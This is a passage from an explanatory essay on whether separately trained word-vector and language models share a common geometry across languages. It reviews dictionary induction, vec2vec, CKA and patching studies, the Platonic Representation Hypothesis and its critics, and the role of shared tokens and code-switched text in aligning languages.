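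### Where the shapes or the search fail

Conneau and colleagues had mostly tested large European languages, using Wikipedia text for both languages. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018) tried Conneau's method on harder cases in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*. The table's first four rows are from Conneau and colleagues, who compared it with a method that used a 5,000-word dictionary. The rest are from Søgaard and colleagues, who compared it with a method whose only starting pairs were words spelled identically in both languages.

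| English to | No word pairs | With word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.7% | 81.4% |
| German | 74.0% | 73.5% |
| Russian | 44.0% | 51.7% |
| Chinese | 32.5% | 42.7% |
| Hungarian | 45.1% | 46.6% |
| Greek | 0.1% | 43.0% |
| Estonian | 0.0% | 31.5% |
| Finnish | 0.1% | 28.0% |

The Finnish score was still zero with a 1.7-billion-word corpus, so a shortage of text did not cause the failure. Matching Estonian to Finnish, a closely related language, scored 29.6%.

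Matching failed even for English and Spanish when the two sides used different kinds of text. Accuracy was close to zero when one side came from parliamentary debates and the other from medical documents or Wikipedia. Conneau and colleagues had seen a smaller drop for English to Italian, which scored 66% with Wikipedia on both sides but 45% with general web text, a gap they attributed mainly to the corpora. Articles on the same subjects make the two languages' patterns of co-occurrence more alike, even though the articles aren't translations of each other.

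The most surprising failure came from using different learning algorithms for the two languages. With skip-gram vectors for both English and Spanish, accuracy was 81.9%. When Søgaard and colleagues retrained only the Spanish vectors with CBOW, a related method that predicts a word from its neighbours, accuracy fell to 0%. The distances between vectors evidently depend on the learning algorithm as well as the text. A multilingual language model trains on all its languages with the same algorithm, so it at least avoids this problem.

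These zeros could mean that the two shapes don't match or that the search missed the match. For Finnish, the failure was largely in the search. Starting from identically spelled words was enough to make it succeed, and about one adversarial run in ten succeeded without them. The self-learning method of Artetxe and colleagues, trained on different text, reached 32.6% with no word pairs. But *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2020) reports that self-learning methods still scored 0% on many distant pairs, including English and Japanese, because the first match was too poor for later rounds to improve.

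A better search would not make every language pair match well. For English to Finnish, the best earlier method that Artetxe and colleagues list reached only 32.9% accuracy with a 5,000-word dictionary. Part of the shortfall may come from scoring a language with so many word forms against a fixed list, but the shapes formed by the two languages' word vectors do differ. Søgaard and colleagues drew graphs linking frequent English nouns to their nearest neighbours and did the same for the Spanish translations. The two graphs had the same structure in only one of ten samples. *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation* (2018) reports that the best linear map varies from one neighbourhood of words to another, and varies more between distant neighbourhoods. A single rotation for the whole vocabulary therefore only approximates the match between two languages, and does so poorly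 for some pairs.

### Translating between models

Researchers have since extended the approach from words to whole passages. A text encoder turns a passage into a single vector, and two encoders generally give the same passage unrelated vectors. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a system that learns to convert one encoder's vectors into another's without examples of the same passage encoded by both. It converts vectors by way of a shared intermediate space. Adversarial training makes the output resemble the target encoder's vectors. Other parts of the training objective keep the similarities between passages intact and ensure that a vector converted to the other encoder's space and back stays close to the original.

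They trained it on a million English passages for each encoder, then checked how often the closest of 8,192 target vectors to a converted vector was the correct one. This happened 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the pair of encoders, and the average cosine with the correct vector was between 0.74 and 0.92. Some of the encoders were built on the same underlying network and were compatible before conversion. For encoders built on different networks, unconverted vectors had cosines near 0 with the correct vectors, which were almost never the closest.

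These figures come from the best of several training runs. In a separate test between unrelated encoders, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy in the time allowed. Accuracy also depended on the amount of text. For one pair, it was 92% with a million passages from the first encoder, 81% with 50,000 and 1% with 10,000. On medical records, which were unlike the training text, accuracy between unrelated encoders ranged from 1% to 60%.

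Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, got similar or better results with little more than the distance-table method. The procedure sorts each encoder's vectors into about 20 clusters, tabulates the similarities between cluster centres, and looks for the pairing π that makes the two tables agree best:

π* = argmax Σ_i Σ_j S_A(i, j) · S_B(π(i), π(j))

It repeats this 30 times to average out bad matches, then uses Procrustes and refinement. Given 60,000 passages, it ran in under ten minutes on an ordinary processor and found the right vector 96% to 100% of the time. The final map is linear and close to a rotation, so the complicated networks in vec2vec were apparently unnecessary.

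In both studies, the two encoders read English passages from the same collection, so neither study matched two languages. This is a much easier setting than English and Finnish web text. The studies show that different networks can arrive at nearly the same shape for the same kind of text, but they don't test whether the same holds for whole language models trained on different languages. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that researchers have also matched speech to text in this way, but that unsupervised methods still perform worse than fully supervised ones.

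### A message from another star

Suppose astronomers receive a radio message in an alien language, with as much text as a large language model trains on. The message would contain no English, so translators would have no glossaries, bilingual documents or quotations to help them. English and Chinese web pages contain too many of these for anyone to filter them all out. Passages about hydrogen and prime numbers might help translators get started, but if the aliens write mostly about social customs that humans don't share, the message and human writing might have too little in common to be matched.

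A more down-to-earth version of the problem is whale communication, the motivation for Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*. Their learner has a set of possible translators, texts x₁ to x_m in the unknown language, and a language model ρ that rates how plausible a piece of English is. It picks the translator whose output is most plausible overall:

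θ̂ = argmin_θ Σ_i log( 1 / ρ(f_θ(x_i)) )

The error rate is the share of texts on which this translator disagrees with the true translator, which they imagine as a mermaid fluent in both languages.

In a small example, the Welsh sentences are "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". In the English text, sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks and herring eat tiny crustaceans. "Bwytaodd" is in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only "siarc" appears twice in one sentence, and only sharks eat their own kind in the English text, so "siarc" should be "shark". "Eog" is then "salmon", because it is the only other thing a "siarc" eats, and "bennog" is "herring", because an "eog" eats it.

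In the general version, each language has a network of facts such as who eats whom. English covers n things with an average of d links each, and the other language covers r of them. Agreement between the two networks is α, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 99% probability, the error is at most of the order of

log n / (α² d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m)

More text shrinks only the second term, and halving that term takes four times as much text. If the agreement α is halved, the learner needs four times as much text to keep the second term the same, and the first term quadruples regardless of the amount of text. The first term covers ambiguities like the interchangeable dog and cat, and only more links per thing or more agreement can reduce it. The paper therefore reaches the less intuitive conclusion that a richer language is easier to translate.

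The bound is too loose to estimate how much text real languages would need. If both languages cover the same 10,000 things and α is one half, the full version puts the maximum error above 100% at any density of links, so it guarantees nothing. Goldwasser and colleagues checked the pattern on random artificial languages whose networks had only about ten things each.

Their second model drops the networks and assumes only that some texts are nonsense in any language, such as a claim to have died three times tomorrow. If α is now the share of texts that both languages rule out, the error is of the order of

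log |Θ| / (α · min(m, |T|))

where |Θ| is the number of possible translators and |T| the number of texts the source language allows. The logarithm measures how long a description of the translator has to be. Ignoring constants, learning without translated pairs therefore takes about 1/α times as much text as learning with them, provided that the language is complex enough and the translator simple enough. A rotation is simple in this sense: in 300 dimensions, 44,850 numbers describe it, however many words it has to translate.

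A translator that makes the same mistake every time can still be caught if the mistake eventually produces implausible text. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine one that always translates "reef" as "ocean basin". Each sentence may sound fine on its own, but eventually the translations put sea turtles in the ocean basin. GPT-3 assigned a passage like that about a thousand times lower probability than a similar one about a reef. This works only when the mistake conflicts with something English speakers know. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

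Neither result accounts for computing time, so a translation could be recoverable in principle but still too hard to find, much as adversarial training failed to find a usable English–Finnish match. Both results also assume a learner that explicitly searches for a translator, whereas a language model trained on English and the alien text only has to predict each of them.

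## Do models trained separately on different languages end up alike?

Comparing a model trained only on English with one trained only on German is one way to find out what prediction alone produces. The two models share no parameters, so neither could have influenced the other during training.

Zhou and colleagues made this comparison with Goldfish, small next-token models each trained on a single language. They compared 36 pairs drawn from nine languages (English, German, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese). The main models each have 125 million parameters and were trained on about 1,000 megabytes of text. They share an architecture, but each has its own vocabulary.

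Web text in one language usually contains some of another, so the researchers ran a language identifier on 5,000 lines from each corpus. At most 0.1% of the lines in the eight non-English corpora were English, or roughly one megabyte per corpus, which they consider too little to matter. This check could not detect German pages translated from pages in the English corpus. Such pages would make the two corpora more alike in content, and similar content made word vectors much easier to match.

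### Comparing two tables of similarities

Since separate models have no directions in common, CKA compares similarities within each model, much like the distance tables for "dog" and "koira". The English model reads n sentences and the German model reads their translations. After subtracting each model's average vector, let K_ij be the dot product of the vectors for English sentences i and j, and L_ij the dot product for their German translations. Then

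CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √( Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij² )

where each sum runs over all pairs of sentences. This is the cosine similarity of the two tables, with each table treated as one long list of numbers. Rotating a model's vectors leaves its table unchanged, and stretching them all equally multiplies the whole table by a constant, so neither affects the score.

In the earlier example with three word pairs, the "alignable" column has a CKA score of exactly 1 against the English vectors, even though every matched pair has a cosine of 0. The "same plane only" column, whose shape is wrong, still scores 0.41. Moving each Finnish word in the alignable column down one row, so that every pair is a mistranslation, lowers that column's score to 0.35. A CKA score therefore needs a baseline, especially when there are few items.

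As a baseline, Zhou and colleagues shuffled the sentences in one language so that each English sentence was paired with something other than its translation. They represented each sentence by a weighted average of its hidden states, giving later tokens more weight because their hidden states draw on more of the sentence. At the last layer, true translations scored 0.78 on average and shuffled pairs scored 0.17. Individual words matched within the translated sentences scored 0.38, compared with a baseline of 0.03.

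Related languages matched better. English and German scored 0.82, while Chinese and Arabic scored 0.64. Difference in syntax predicted the scores better than the other measures of language distance tested. Scores also rose with each increase in the amount of text, from 5 megabytes to 1,000. English matched Tagalog, Swahili, Uzbek and Amharic well above the shuffled baseline too, though the corpora for these languages contained more foreign text. The Swahili corpus, for example, was 1.5% English.

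The Goldfish models share a design, which might make them unusually easy to match. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared five models of about a billion parameters from different research groups, one each for English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian. True translations averaged 0.71 and shuffled ones 0.18.

However, two of these five models are not monolingual. The Italian model was trained on 100 billion tokens of Italian and 100 billion of English (Orlando, Moroni and colleagues, 2024, *Minerva LLMs*). The Polish model began as a copy of Qwen2.5, a multilingual model, and its further training included English as well as Polish (Ociepa, Flis and colleagues, 2025, *Bielik v3 Small*). Without these two models, only three of the ten pairs remain. They score 0.69, 0.70 and 0.84, compared with 0.16 to 0.19 when shuffled. The result still holds, but the Goldfish comparison is cleaner evidence.

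### Rotating one model onto another

A high CKA score suggests that a simple map exists between the two models, but it doesn't identify the map. To find one, Zhou and colleagues took about 5,000 translated sentence pairs for each pair of languages and fitted a Procrustes rotation to four fifths of them. They tested it on the rest by checking whether the vector nearest to each rotated English sentence vector belonged to its translation. They also tried two more flexible maps: an affine map, which can stretch and shift the vectors as well as rotate them, and a small neural network. The table gives averages at the last layer.

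| Map | Correct translation is nearest | Mean squared error | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 2.258 | 0.713 |
| Rotation | 88.7% | 0.689 | 0.713 |
| Affine | 81.4% | 0.439 | 0.762 |
| Small network | 80.9% | 0.456 | 0.760 |

The first two rows show the difference between alignable and aligned. Without a rotation, the models' vectors find translations about as well as guessing among about a thousand candidates, which would succeed about 0.1% of the time. The rotation makes nearly nine in ten retrievals succeed, but CKA is the same before and after.

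The flexible maps put sentences closer to their translations on average but retrieved the correct translation less often. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because retrieval depends on angles, which the flexible maps can distort. Retrieval worked best in the middle of the network, reaching 98.1% for English to French at layer 8 of 12.

Even there, the fit is looser than the retrieval figures suggest. For English paired with French, Russian, Chinese or Arabic, the error left after rotation was 79% to 93% as large as the target vectors. So although the correct translation is usually the nearest sentence, it isn't very near. The error is also spread over many directions, in most of which the target model's vectors hardly vary. That may be why it harms retrieval so little and why more flexible maps couldn't usefully remove it.

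Zhou and colleagues needed translated sentences to fit the rotation, which makes this an easier problem than matching languages without a dictionary. The retrieval results show that a good rotation exists, but not that it could be found from the text alone. The researchers did not try any methods that work without translations.

### Using another model's hidden states

Activation patching can test whether the receiving model can use the rotated vectors. For example, the English model might read "The capital of France is" while the German model reads the German for "The capital of Japan is". Zhou and colleagues replaced the German model's hidden states at "Japan" with the English model's rotated hidden states at "France", from a chosen layer through the last. They reused the rotations from the sentence experiment without refitting them. They counted the patch as a success if it raised the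 probability that the German model assigned to the German name for Paris.

Thirty countries give 870 ways to combine one country's prompt with another's hidden state. Rotated English states succeeded in 66% to 85% of cases across German, French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. The ceiling, measured by patching in the receiving model's own state for the other country, was 76% to 98%. Random vectors with the same overall statistics succeeded about half the time, as one might expect if they were equally likely to raise or lower the probability. Unrotated English states did worse than that, so the German model can't use the information in its original orientation.

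The measure is lenient, though. Any rise in probability counts, so the German model might still answer "Tokyo". Zhou and colleagues describe the patch as flipping the prediction, which is stronger than what they measured. They scored only the first token of each answer, and for each language they chose the starting layer that most clearly separated the rotation from the controls.

A second set of tests between English and German kept the starting layer fixed and covered seven kinds of fact. For capitals, the rotated states succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 98% for the German model's own states. For the continent a country is in, they succeeded only 53% of the time, compared with 88%. Random vectors succeeded in 5% of the continent cases, so the chance level is not always 50%, and each success rate needs to be compared with the control for the same kind of fact.

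Patching can also raise the new answer's probability without favoring it over the original answer. The researchers left the affine map out of their main patching results because it raised the probability of both capitals, and often raised the original one more.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plato’s Key*, set a harder test at Stanford in November 2026. The receiving model had to generate the other model's answer, and they replaced only one hidden state. Their map from model A to model B is

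ẑ_B = μ_B + s R (z_A − μ_A)

where z_A is the hidden state from model A, μ_A and μ_B are the two models' average states, R is a rotation and s is a single number that corrects for scale. They fitted it on fewer than 5,000 facts that both models could recall, then tested it on facts about other subjects.

Across 20 pairings of 12 models, ranging from 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, the median success rate was 41%. Swapping in the receiving model's own state for the other subject succeeded 55% of the time, and controls such as random rotations never exceeded 2.2%. Mapping from model A to B and then from B to C worked almost as well as mapping directly from A to C, which fits the idea that the models arrange facts in roughly the same shape. As in Zhou and colleagues' retrieval test, more flexible maps rarely did better than the rotation.

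This is much stronger evidence that one model can use another's hidden states, but it isn't evidence about models trained on different languages. The example prompts are in English, and these general-purpose models were presumably trained on much of the same English text. It is still an open question whether a German-only model would produce the right answer from an English-only model's hidden state.

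### Why would separate models agree?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. On this view, English text and German text are two sets of shadows of the same world, and good enough models of either will reconstruct that world.

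Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons models might converge. First, the more tasks a model handles, the fewer representations work well for all of them, so models that do more have fewer ways to differ. Second, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Third, neural networks tend to find simple solutions, which narrows the options further.

They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world. The world is a sequence of events, and each kind of data records every event in exactly one way. A model learns to distinguish records that occur close together from records paired at random. At its best, such a model gives records a and b vectors that satisfy

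f(a) · f(b) = log[ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + c

where P(a, b) is the probability of the two occurring together and c is a constant. The logarithm measures how much more often they do so than chance would predict. If "dog" is in one passage in 100 and "barks" is in one in 500, chance would put them together in one passage in 50,000. If they are actually together in one in 5,000, the ratio is 10 and its logarithm is 2.3. In the idealised world, "koira" and "haukkuu" (barks) have exactly the same frequencies, so their vectors have the same dot product, up to the constant.

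Two sets of vectors with identical dot products can differ only by a rotation or reflection. So even in the ideal case, the argument predicts only that separate models can be aligned this way, not that they will already be aligned. Real languages also break its assumptions, because they divide up meanings differently and their speakers write about different things. The proof covers models that learn from pairs, which is closer to how word vectors work than to how a language model predicts the next token.

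Huh and colleagues draw their evidence mainly from vision models and from comparisons between vision and language models. More capable models agreed more, but the agreement between language and vision models reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers leave open whether this score reflects strong alignment plus noise or weak alignment with a lot left to explain.

### Which parts of the evidence survive the critics?

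Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that much of the apparent convergence comes from the way researchers measure it. Unrelated sets of vectors get higher CKA scores when they have more dimensions relative to the number of items. Larger models have more dimensions, so they look more alike even if they aren't. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score, which is more likely to be high by chance when the models have more layers.

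Their correction shuffles the pairing many times and finds the score τ that only 5% of shuffles exceed. A raw score s then becomes

s_cal = max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

If researchers report the best pair of layers, they have to pick the best pair in each shuffled run too. Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairings of language and vision models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a score based on Procrustes rotation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. But for a measure of how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours the two models share, it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

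*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the distinction between local and global measures is the wrong one. Counting shared neighbours is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. Either difference could explain why only one of them survived the correction. The paper therefore tests a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, it links all 1,024 items into a single network with the smallest total length, then counts how many links the two networks share. This agreement also survived the correction and generally rose with model size.

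The scores dropped at both scales when the distances also had to agree. The local score kept 86% of its value under a mild requirement and 6% under a strict one. The strict result is not surprising, because a 1% mismatch in one distance cuts that link's contribution by almost two thirds. The advantage of larger models also faded as the requirement tightened, which is more informative than the drop in scores. Models seem to converge on which things are related much more than on how far apart those things are.

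Neither critique compared models of different languages. The CKA scores are the most vulnerable of Zhou and colleagues' results, but the study included a shuffled control and compared last layers without searching for the best match. Using the average shuffled score, 0.17, as τ in the correction lowers 0.78 to about 0.73. This estimate is rough because Zhou and colleagues shuffled each pair only once, and a proper threshold would be somewhat higher than the average shuffled score. Still, the similarity is far too large for the number of dimensions to explain. The critics also mainly challenged a different claim, that similarity grows with model size. Zhou and colleagues found that it grows with the amount of text, including between the 100-megabyte and 1,000-megabyte models, which have the same architecture.

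This criticism doesn't apply to the retrieval result, because the researchers tested the rotation on sentences they hadn't used to fit it. Extra dimensions might make the fit look better on its training sentences, but they wouldn't help it find the correct translation of a new one. The result looks a lot like what the critics describe, since the nearest sentence is mostly the same across models and the large leftover error shows that their representations have different shapes. The criticism doesn't apply to the patching result either, because it doesn't use a similarity score, but that result is limited by a lenient measure and a small set of facts.

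### Similar shapes without shared directions

In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that applies to next-token prediction and to languages. They generated sentences in two artificial languages from tree-shaped grammars. The languages share the rules for the upper levels of a tree, which stand for meaning, but have different rules and symbols for the lower levels, which stand for vocabulary and surface grammar. Two sentences are translations of each other if their trees have the same upper levels.

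The best way to predict the next token in such a language is to use the tokens so far to infer the abstract symbols above them in the tree, then use those symbols to predict what comes next. A model that predicts either language well therefore has to estimate the same abstract symbols, even if it is trained on only that language. This would explain why a model trained to predict Finnish might end up resembling a model of English.

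Models trained separately on the two languages behaved as the theory predicts. Translations had similar neighbours in the middle layers and less similar ones near the input and output, where the models handle the tokens of one language. Similarity was stronger when the languages shared more levels, and it emerged only once a model had enough text to learn the shared levels. Zhou and colleagues' CKA scores varied little from layer to layer, which fits the theory less well, although their retrieval scores peaked in the middle. The theory also assumes that languages share an abstract level without explaining why. The obvious candidate explanation is that their speakers live in the same world.

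Similarity alone did not produce alignment, even when Doshi and colleagues trained a single model on both languages. They trained a classifier to identify an abstract symbol from the model's hidden states in one language, then tested it in the other. If no sentence mixed the two languages, the classifier transferred poorly however much text the model was trained on. When they replaced a fraction of the phrases with their counterparts in the other language, the classifier began to transfer, and the amount of training text this required was inversely proportional to that fraction.

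The Helsinki model showed signs of alignment even though its training data contained no deliberately mixed sentences. English and Finnish web text share names, numerals and occasional quotations, whereas the two artificial languages shared no tokens.

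## What in the training data connects the languages?

Even within a single model, two languages can form similar shapes that point in different directions, so something has to rotate one to match the other. The obvious candidates are anchors: names and numerals that look the same in both languages, passages that mix the two, and translations. Similar subject matter could also make the shapes easier to match, though it doesn't link particular words.

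### How a link could pull two languages together

A token that occurs in both languages, such as "Nokia", has a single embedding at the input and a single vector at the output. The model makes the probability of token w proportional to exp(u_w · h), where u_w is the token's output vector and h is the last hidden state. When w is the token that actually comes next, training pushes h in the direction

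u_w − Σ_k p_k u_k

At each position, training pushes the model's last hidden state toward the output vector of the correct next token and away from the average of all the output vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. So whenever "Nokia" comes next, training pushes the hidden state toward the same vector, whether the sentence is Finnish or English. This somewhat favors earlier layers that represent the words leading up to "Nokia" similarly in both languages.

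Text that mixes languages can also link words that look nothing alike. Suppose an English page contains "the vet calmed the koira until it stopped barking", where "koira" is Finnish for "dog". The model has already learned to predict "barking" near "dog". If its hidden state for "koira" resembles the one for "dog", the same layers will predict "barking" here too.

When a Finnish sentence follows its English original, a model can predict the Finnish much more easily by looking back at the English. Training therefore rewards the model for linking "dog" to "koira", but the two words' vectors don't have to point in the same direction, since a layer could learn to rotate one into the other. Developers deliberately add some translations to the training text in pairs, known as parallel data. Others are included by accident in ordinary web pages, such as a hotel's site in two languages.

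Similar subject matter affects only the shapes of the languages' vector spaces. Matching word vectors across two languages failed when the vectors were trained on different kinds of text, and a multilingual model might also align languages poorly in that case.

### Removing the shared words

Pires and colleagues had guessed that multilingual BERT aligns languages through the word pieces they share. K, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* by creating "Fake English". They shifted the code of every character in the English Wikipedia by a large constant, so the text kept its grammar and word frequencies but shared no characters with any other language. They then trained one BERT on English and Spanish and another on Fake English and Spanish. They fine-tuned the first on English examples of the three-way task about whether one sentence follows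 from another, and the second on the same task in Fake English. The first model scored 72.3% in Spanish and the second 70.9%. The drop was 0.5 points for Hindi and 0.7 for Russian.

K and colleagues also paired English with Fake English. A model fine-tuned on Fake English scored 78.0% in Fake English and 77.5% in English. Such a pair is useful because the languages differ only in their tokens, and researchers know the correct translation of every word. But it is also an easy test, because the grammar is the same and every word has exactly one counterpart, which is used in the same way. If both languages use the same text, their tables of distances should be nearly identical, which is never true of English and Finnish. The results for Spanish, Hindi and Russian are therefore more informative.

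Those results depended on more than word frequencies. When K and colleagues randomly swapped word pieces within the training sentences, accuracy in Hindi fell from 59.6% to 43.1%. When they replaced the Hindi text with random words drawn at their usual frequencies, it fell to 36.3%, close to the 33% expected from guessing.

Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, compared more of the possible explanations. They trained eight-layer models to fill in hidden words on English paired with French, Russian or Chinese. They removed anchors such as "DNA" and "Paris" by labelling every word with its language, so that the English "Paris" and the French "Paris" became different tokens. They added anchors by using a dictionary to replace some words with translations. They also gave each language its own copy of some parts of the model. The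 table shows the change in points from the standard model, averaged over the three languages.

| Change | Does one sentence follow from another? | Finding names | Parsing grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia for English, general web text for the other language | −1.4 | −6.2 | −2.5 |
| No shared words | −1.1 | −2.4 | −0.9 |
| Extra anchors from a dictionary | +1.8 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Separate embeddings | −4.5 | −4.1 | −1.8 |
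| Separate layers 1 to 3 | −3.4 | −5.3 | −2.8 |
| Separate layers 1 to 6 | −22.6 | −38.7 | −17.8 |

Sharing the model's parameters mattered far more than sharing words. With separate embeddings and six separate layers, accuracy on the first task fell to about chance in Russian and Chinese. Wu and colleagues suggested that the representations of different languages have a similar structure anyway, and that a model with limited capacity saves space by making them overlap. But ordinary next-token models share all their layers between languages, so parameter sharing can't explain why some of them align languages better than others.

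Removing the shared words left other links between the languages in place. BERT's training replaces some words with a special marker, which both languages share, and others with random words from the vocabulary, which can put a French word into an English sentence. Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, tried to cut these links too. They trained very small BERTs on a simple English New Testament and a Fake English copy of it. Their score averages how often the nearest neighbour of a word or sentence in the other language is its counterpart, and a perfect score is 1.

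| Change | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| Separate special markers | 0.66 |
| No random replacements | 0.68 |
| Separate position vectors | 0.30 |
| All three | 0.12 |
| All three, in a much larger model | 0.00 |
| Different halves of the New Testament for the two languages | 0.25 |
| Fake English written backwards | 0.01 |

Position vectors, which encode each word's place in the sentence for BERT, were the most important of the three links. They can connect the first word of an English sentence to the first word of a Fake English one. The drop from 0.70 to 0.25 suggests that subject matter has a large effect, although these models were also trained on half as much text per language and fitted it less well.

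Reversing the word order of an otherwise identical language almost destroyed the alignment, but the effect was milder with real languages. In a model of English, German and Hindi, reversing the German text lowered accuracy in German from 57% to 41% and left Hindi about the same. Removing all three links lowered German to 37% and Hindi from 45% to 38%.

### A different answer from next-token models

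By 2020 the evidence suggested that shared vocabulary was a minor factor. Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with 24 next-token models, each trained on English and one other language. They split words into tokens the same way throughout and varied only which tokens the two languages shared. One version shared every token that occurs in both languages. Another shared only the half of those tokens that XLM-R judged most similar in use across the two languages, and a third shared only the other half, which includes false friends such as "pie" (Spanish for "foot"). The last version shared no tokens. The table gives accuracy on the same three-way task after fine-tuning on English.

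| Tested in | All shared | Similar meanings only | Different meanings only | None shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6% | 74.0% | 74.6% | 42.7% |
| German | 69.4% | 70.0% | 69.3% | 35.0% |
| Turkish | 49.5% | 56.1% | 52.3% | 37.8% |
| Chinese | 63.3% | 60.4% | 55.9% | 36.4% |
| Arabic | 61.3% | 61.1% | 49.4% | 32.9% |
| Swahili | 48.2% | 49.3% | 43.5% | 33.8% |

Without shared tokens, most scores fell close to chance, though all the models still scored 75% or more in English. Shared tokens with similar meanings were especially helpful in Arabic and Chinese, even though they make up only 10% to 20% of the text. Many of them are English words that appear in Arabic or Chinese sentences, so removing shared tokens also removed much of the effect of mixed-language text.

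The training text came from a collection of translated sentences, shuffled so that translations appeared together only by chance. The subject matter therefore matched closely across languages, but this wasn't enough for good transfer. Some alignment remained in the hidden states. Tokens with similar meanings were closer across languages than tokens with different meanings, but the gap was much smaller than when the languages shared tokens.

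It isn't clear why removing shared tokens lowered scores by about one point in 2019 and by 12 to 34 points here. BERT's random replacements may have helped, though they made little difference on their own in Dufter and Schütze's small models. Training time may also explain the difference. Dufter and Schütze found that alignment rose late, when the model had almost stopped getting better at filling in words, and Kallini and colleagues say longer training might change their results. A fair comparison would train both kinds of model on the same text for the same time.

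### Foreign text in "monolingual" corpora

Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, ran a language identifier over six corpora labelled as English and found between 300,000 and 406 million non-English tokens in each. These tokens made up less than 1% of the text, but they included bilingual passages and some translations. The English model T5 labelled parts of speech in German and Portuguese better than multilingual BERT did, even though a classifier had filtered T5's training text for English.

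For RoBERTa-large, another English model, accuracy in a language correlated at 0.67 with how much of that language was accidentally included in the training text, and at only 0.30 with how similar its syntax is to that of English. The correlation with the amount of text was weaker for BERT and T5, perhaps because they replace many unfamiliar characters with a placeholder. Blevins and Zettlemoyer did not retrain the models without the foreign text, and they doubt that anyone could filter it all out.

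In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) searched the 780 billion training tokens of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, for bilingual text and translations pairing English with any of 44 other languages. About 1.4% of the passages were bilingual, and 0.34% contained at least one translated sentence. These passages yielded more than 30 million translated sentence pairs, with thousands for even the rarest languages, though nobody had added them on purpose. In a hand-checked sample of 100 English–French passages, a fifth contained translations and another fifth contained looser matches such as summaries. Most of the rest contained foreign names and titles, conversations that switched languages, or unrelated text on the same page.

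Briakou and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the passages that contained translations, which made up only 0.5% of the training examples. Removing these passages from the training data lowered a one-billion-parameter model's BLEU score for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English from 12.5 to 5.1. With eight billion parameters, the score fell only from 24.0 to 22.2. Accidental translations therefore help models translate, especially small ones, but the experiment didn't measure alignment. A model's ability to translate may not reflect how well its languages are aligned, since *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni* (Rooryck, Cai and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Shao and colleagues in which translation depended on bilingual text but other cross-lingual tasks did not.

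In *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how code-switching, which means moving between languages within one text, affects alignment. In the two web collections they examined, only 0.4% of English documents contained Chinese, but about half of the Chinese documents contained English, often in names such as "Microsoft". They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 60 billion English tokens and 600 million Chinese ones, then trained another after replacing every mixed document with an unmixed one. A score for how well translated sentences match inside the model fell from 0.66 to 0.43. When they instead replaced the same number of unmixed documents as a control, the score stayed at 0.66.

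This is good evidence that mixed text matters, but losing the links may not explain the whole drop. The swap replaced about half the Chinese documents, presumably including many on technology and medicine, so it may also have made the subject matter less similar.

Wang and colleagues then compared ways of mixing the two languages. Replacing a word or sentence in English text with its Chinese translation helped more than adding the translation in brackets. This fits the "koira" example. If the English is still there, the model can predict what follows without the Chinese, but after a replacement it has to get that part of the meaning from the Chinese. Adding 100 million Chinese tokens through artificial mixing improved the model's Chinese at least as much as adding two billion tokens of ordinary Chinese text.

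Rooryck and colleagues tested whether the foreign words have to make sense. They trained small next-token models on 100 million words of English, Dutch and Chinese. For some models, another language model first translated scattered words in one third of the text and about half the sentences in another third. These models trained on the mixed text in stages and finished with unmixed documents. They matched English and Chinese sentences correctly 61.4% of the time, compared with 5.5% for models trained only on unmixed text. Words left out of the mixing also became better aligned.

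This alignment did not appear when the researchers inserted random foreign words instead, so the foreign words had to fit their context. Without mixing, matching between English and Dutch did not fail in the same way, presumably because their shared alphabet gives them many tokens in common. But the program that wrote the mixed text could already use all three languages, so the mixing supplied something like a dictionary. Mixing in web text is rarer and messier, and may produce less alignment.

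### Adding translations on purpose

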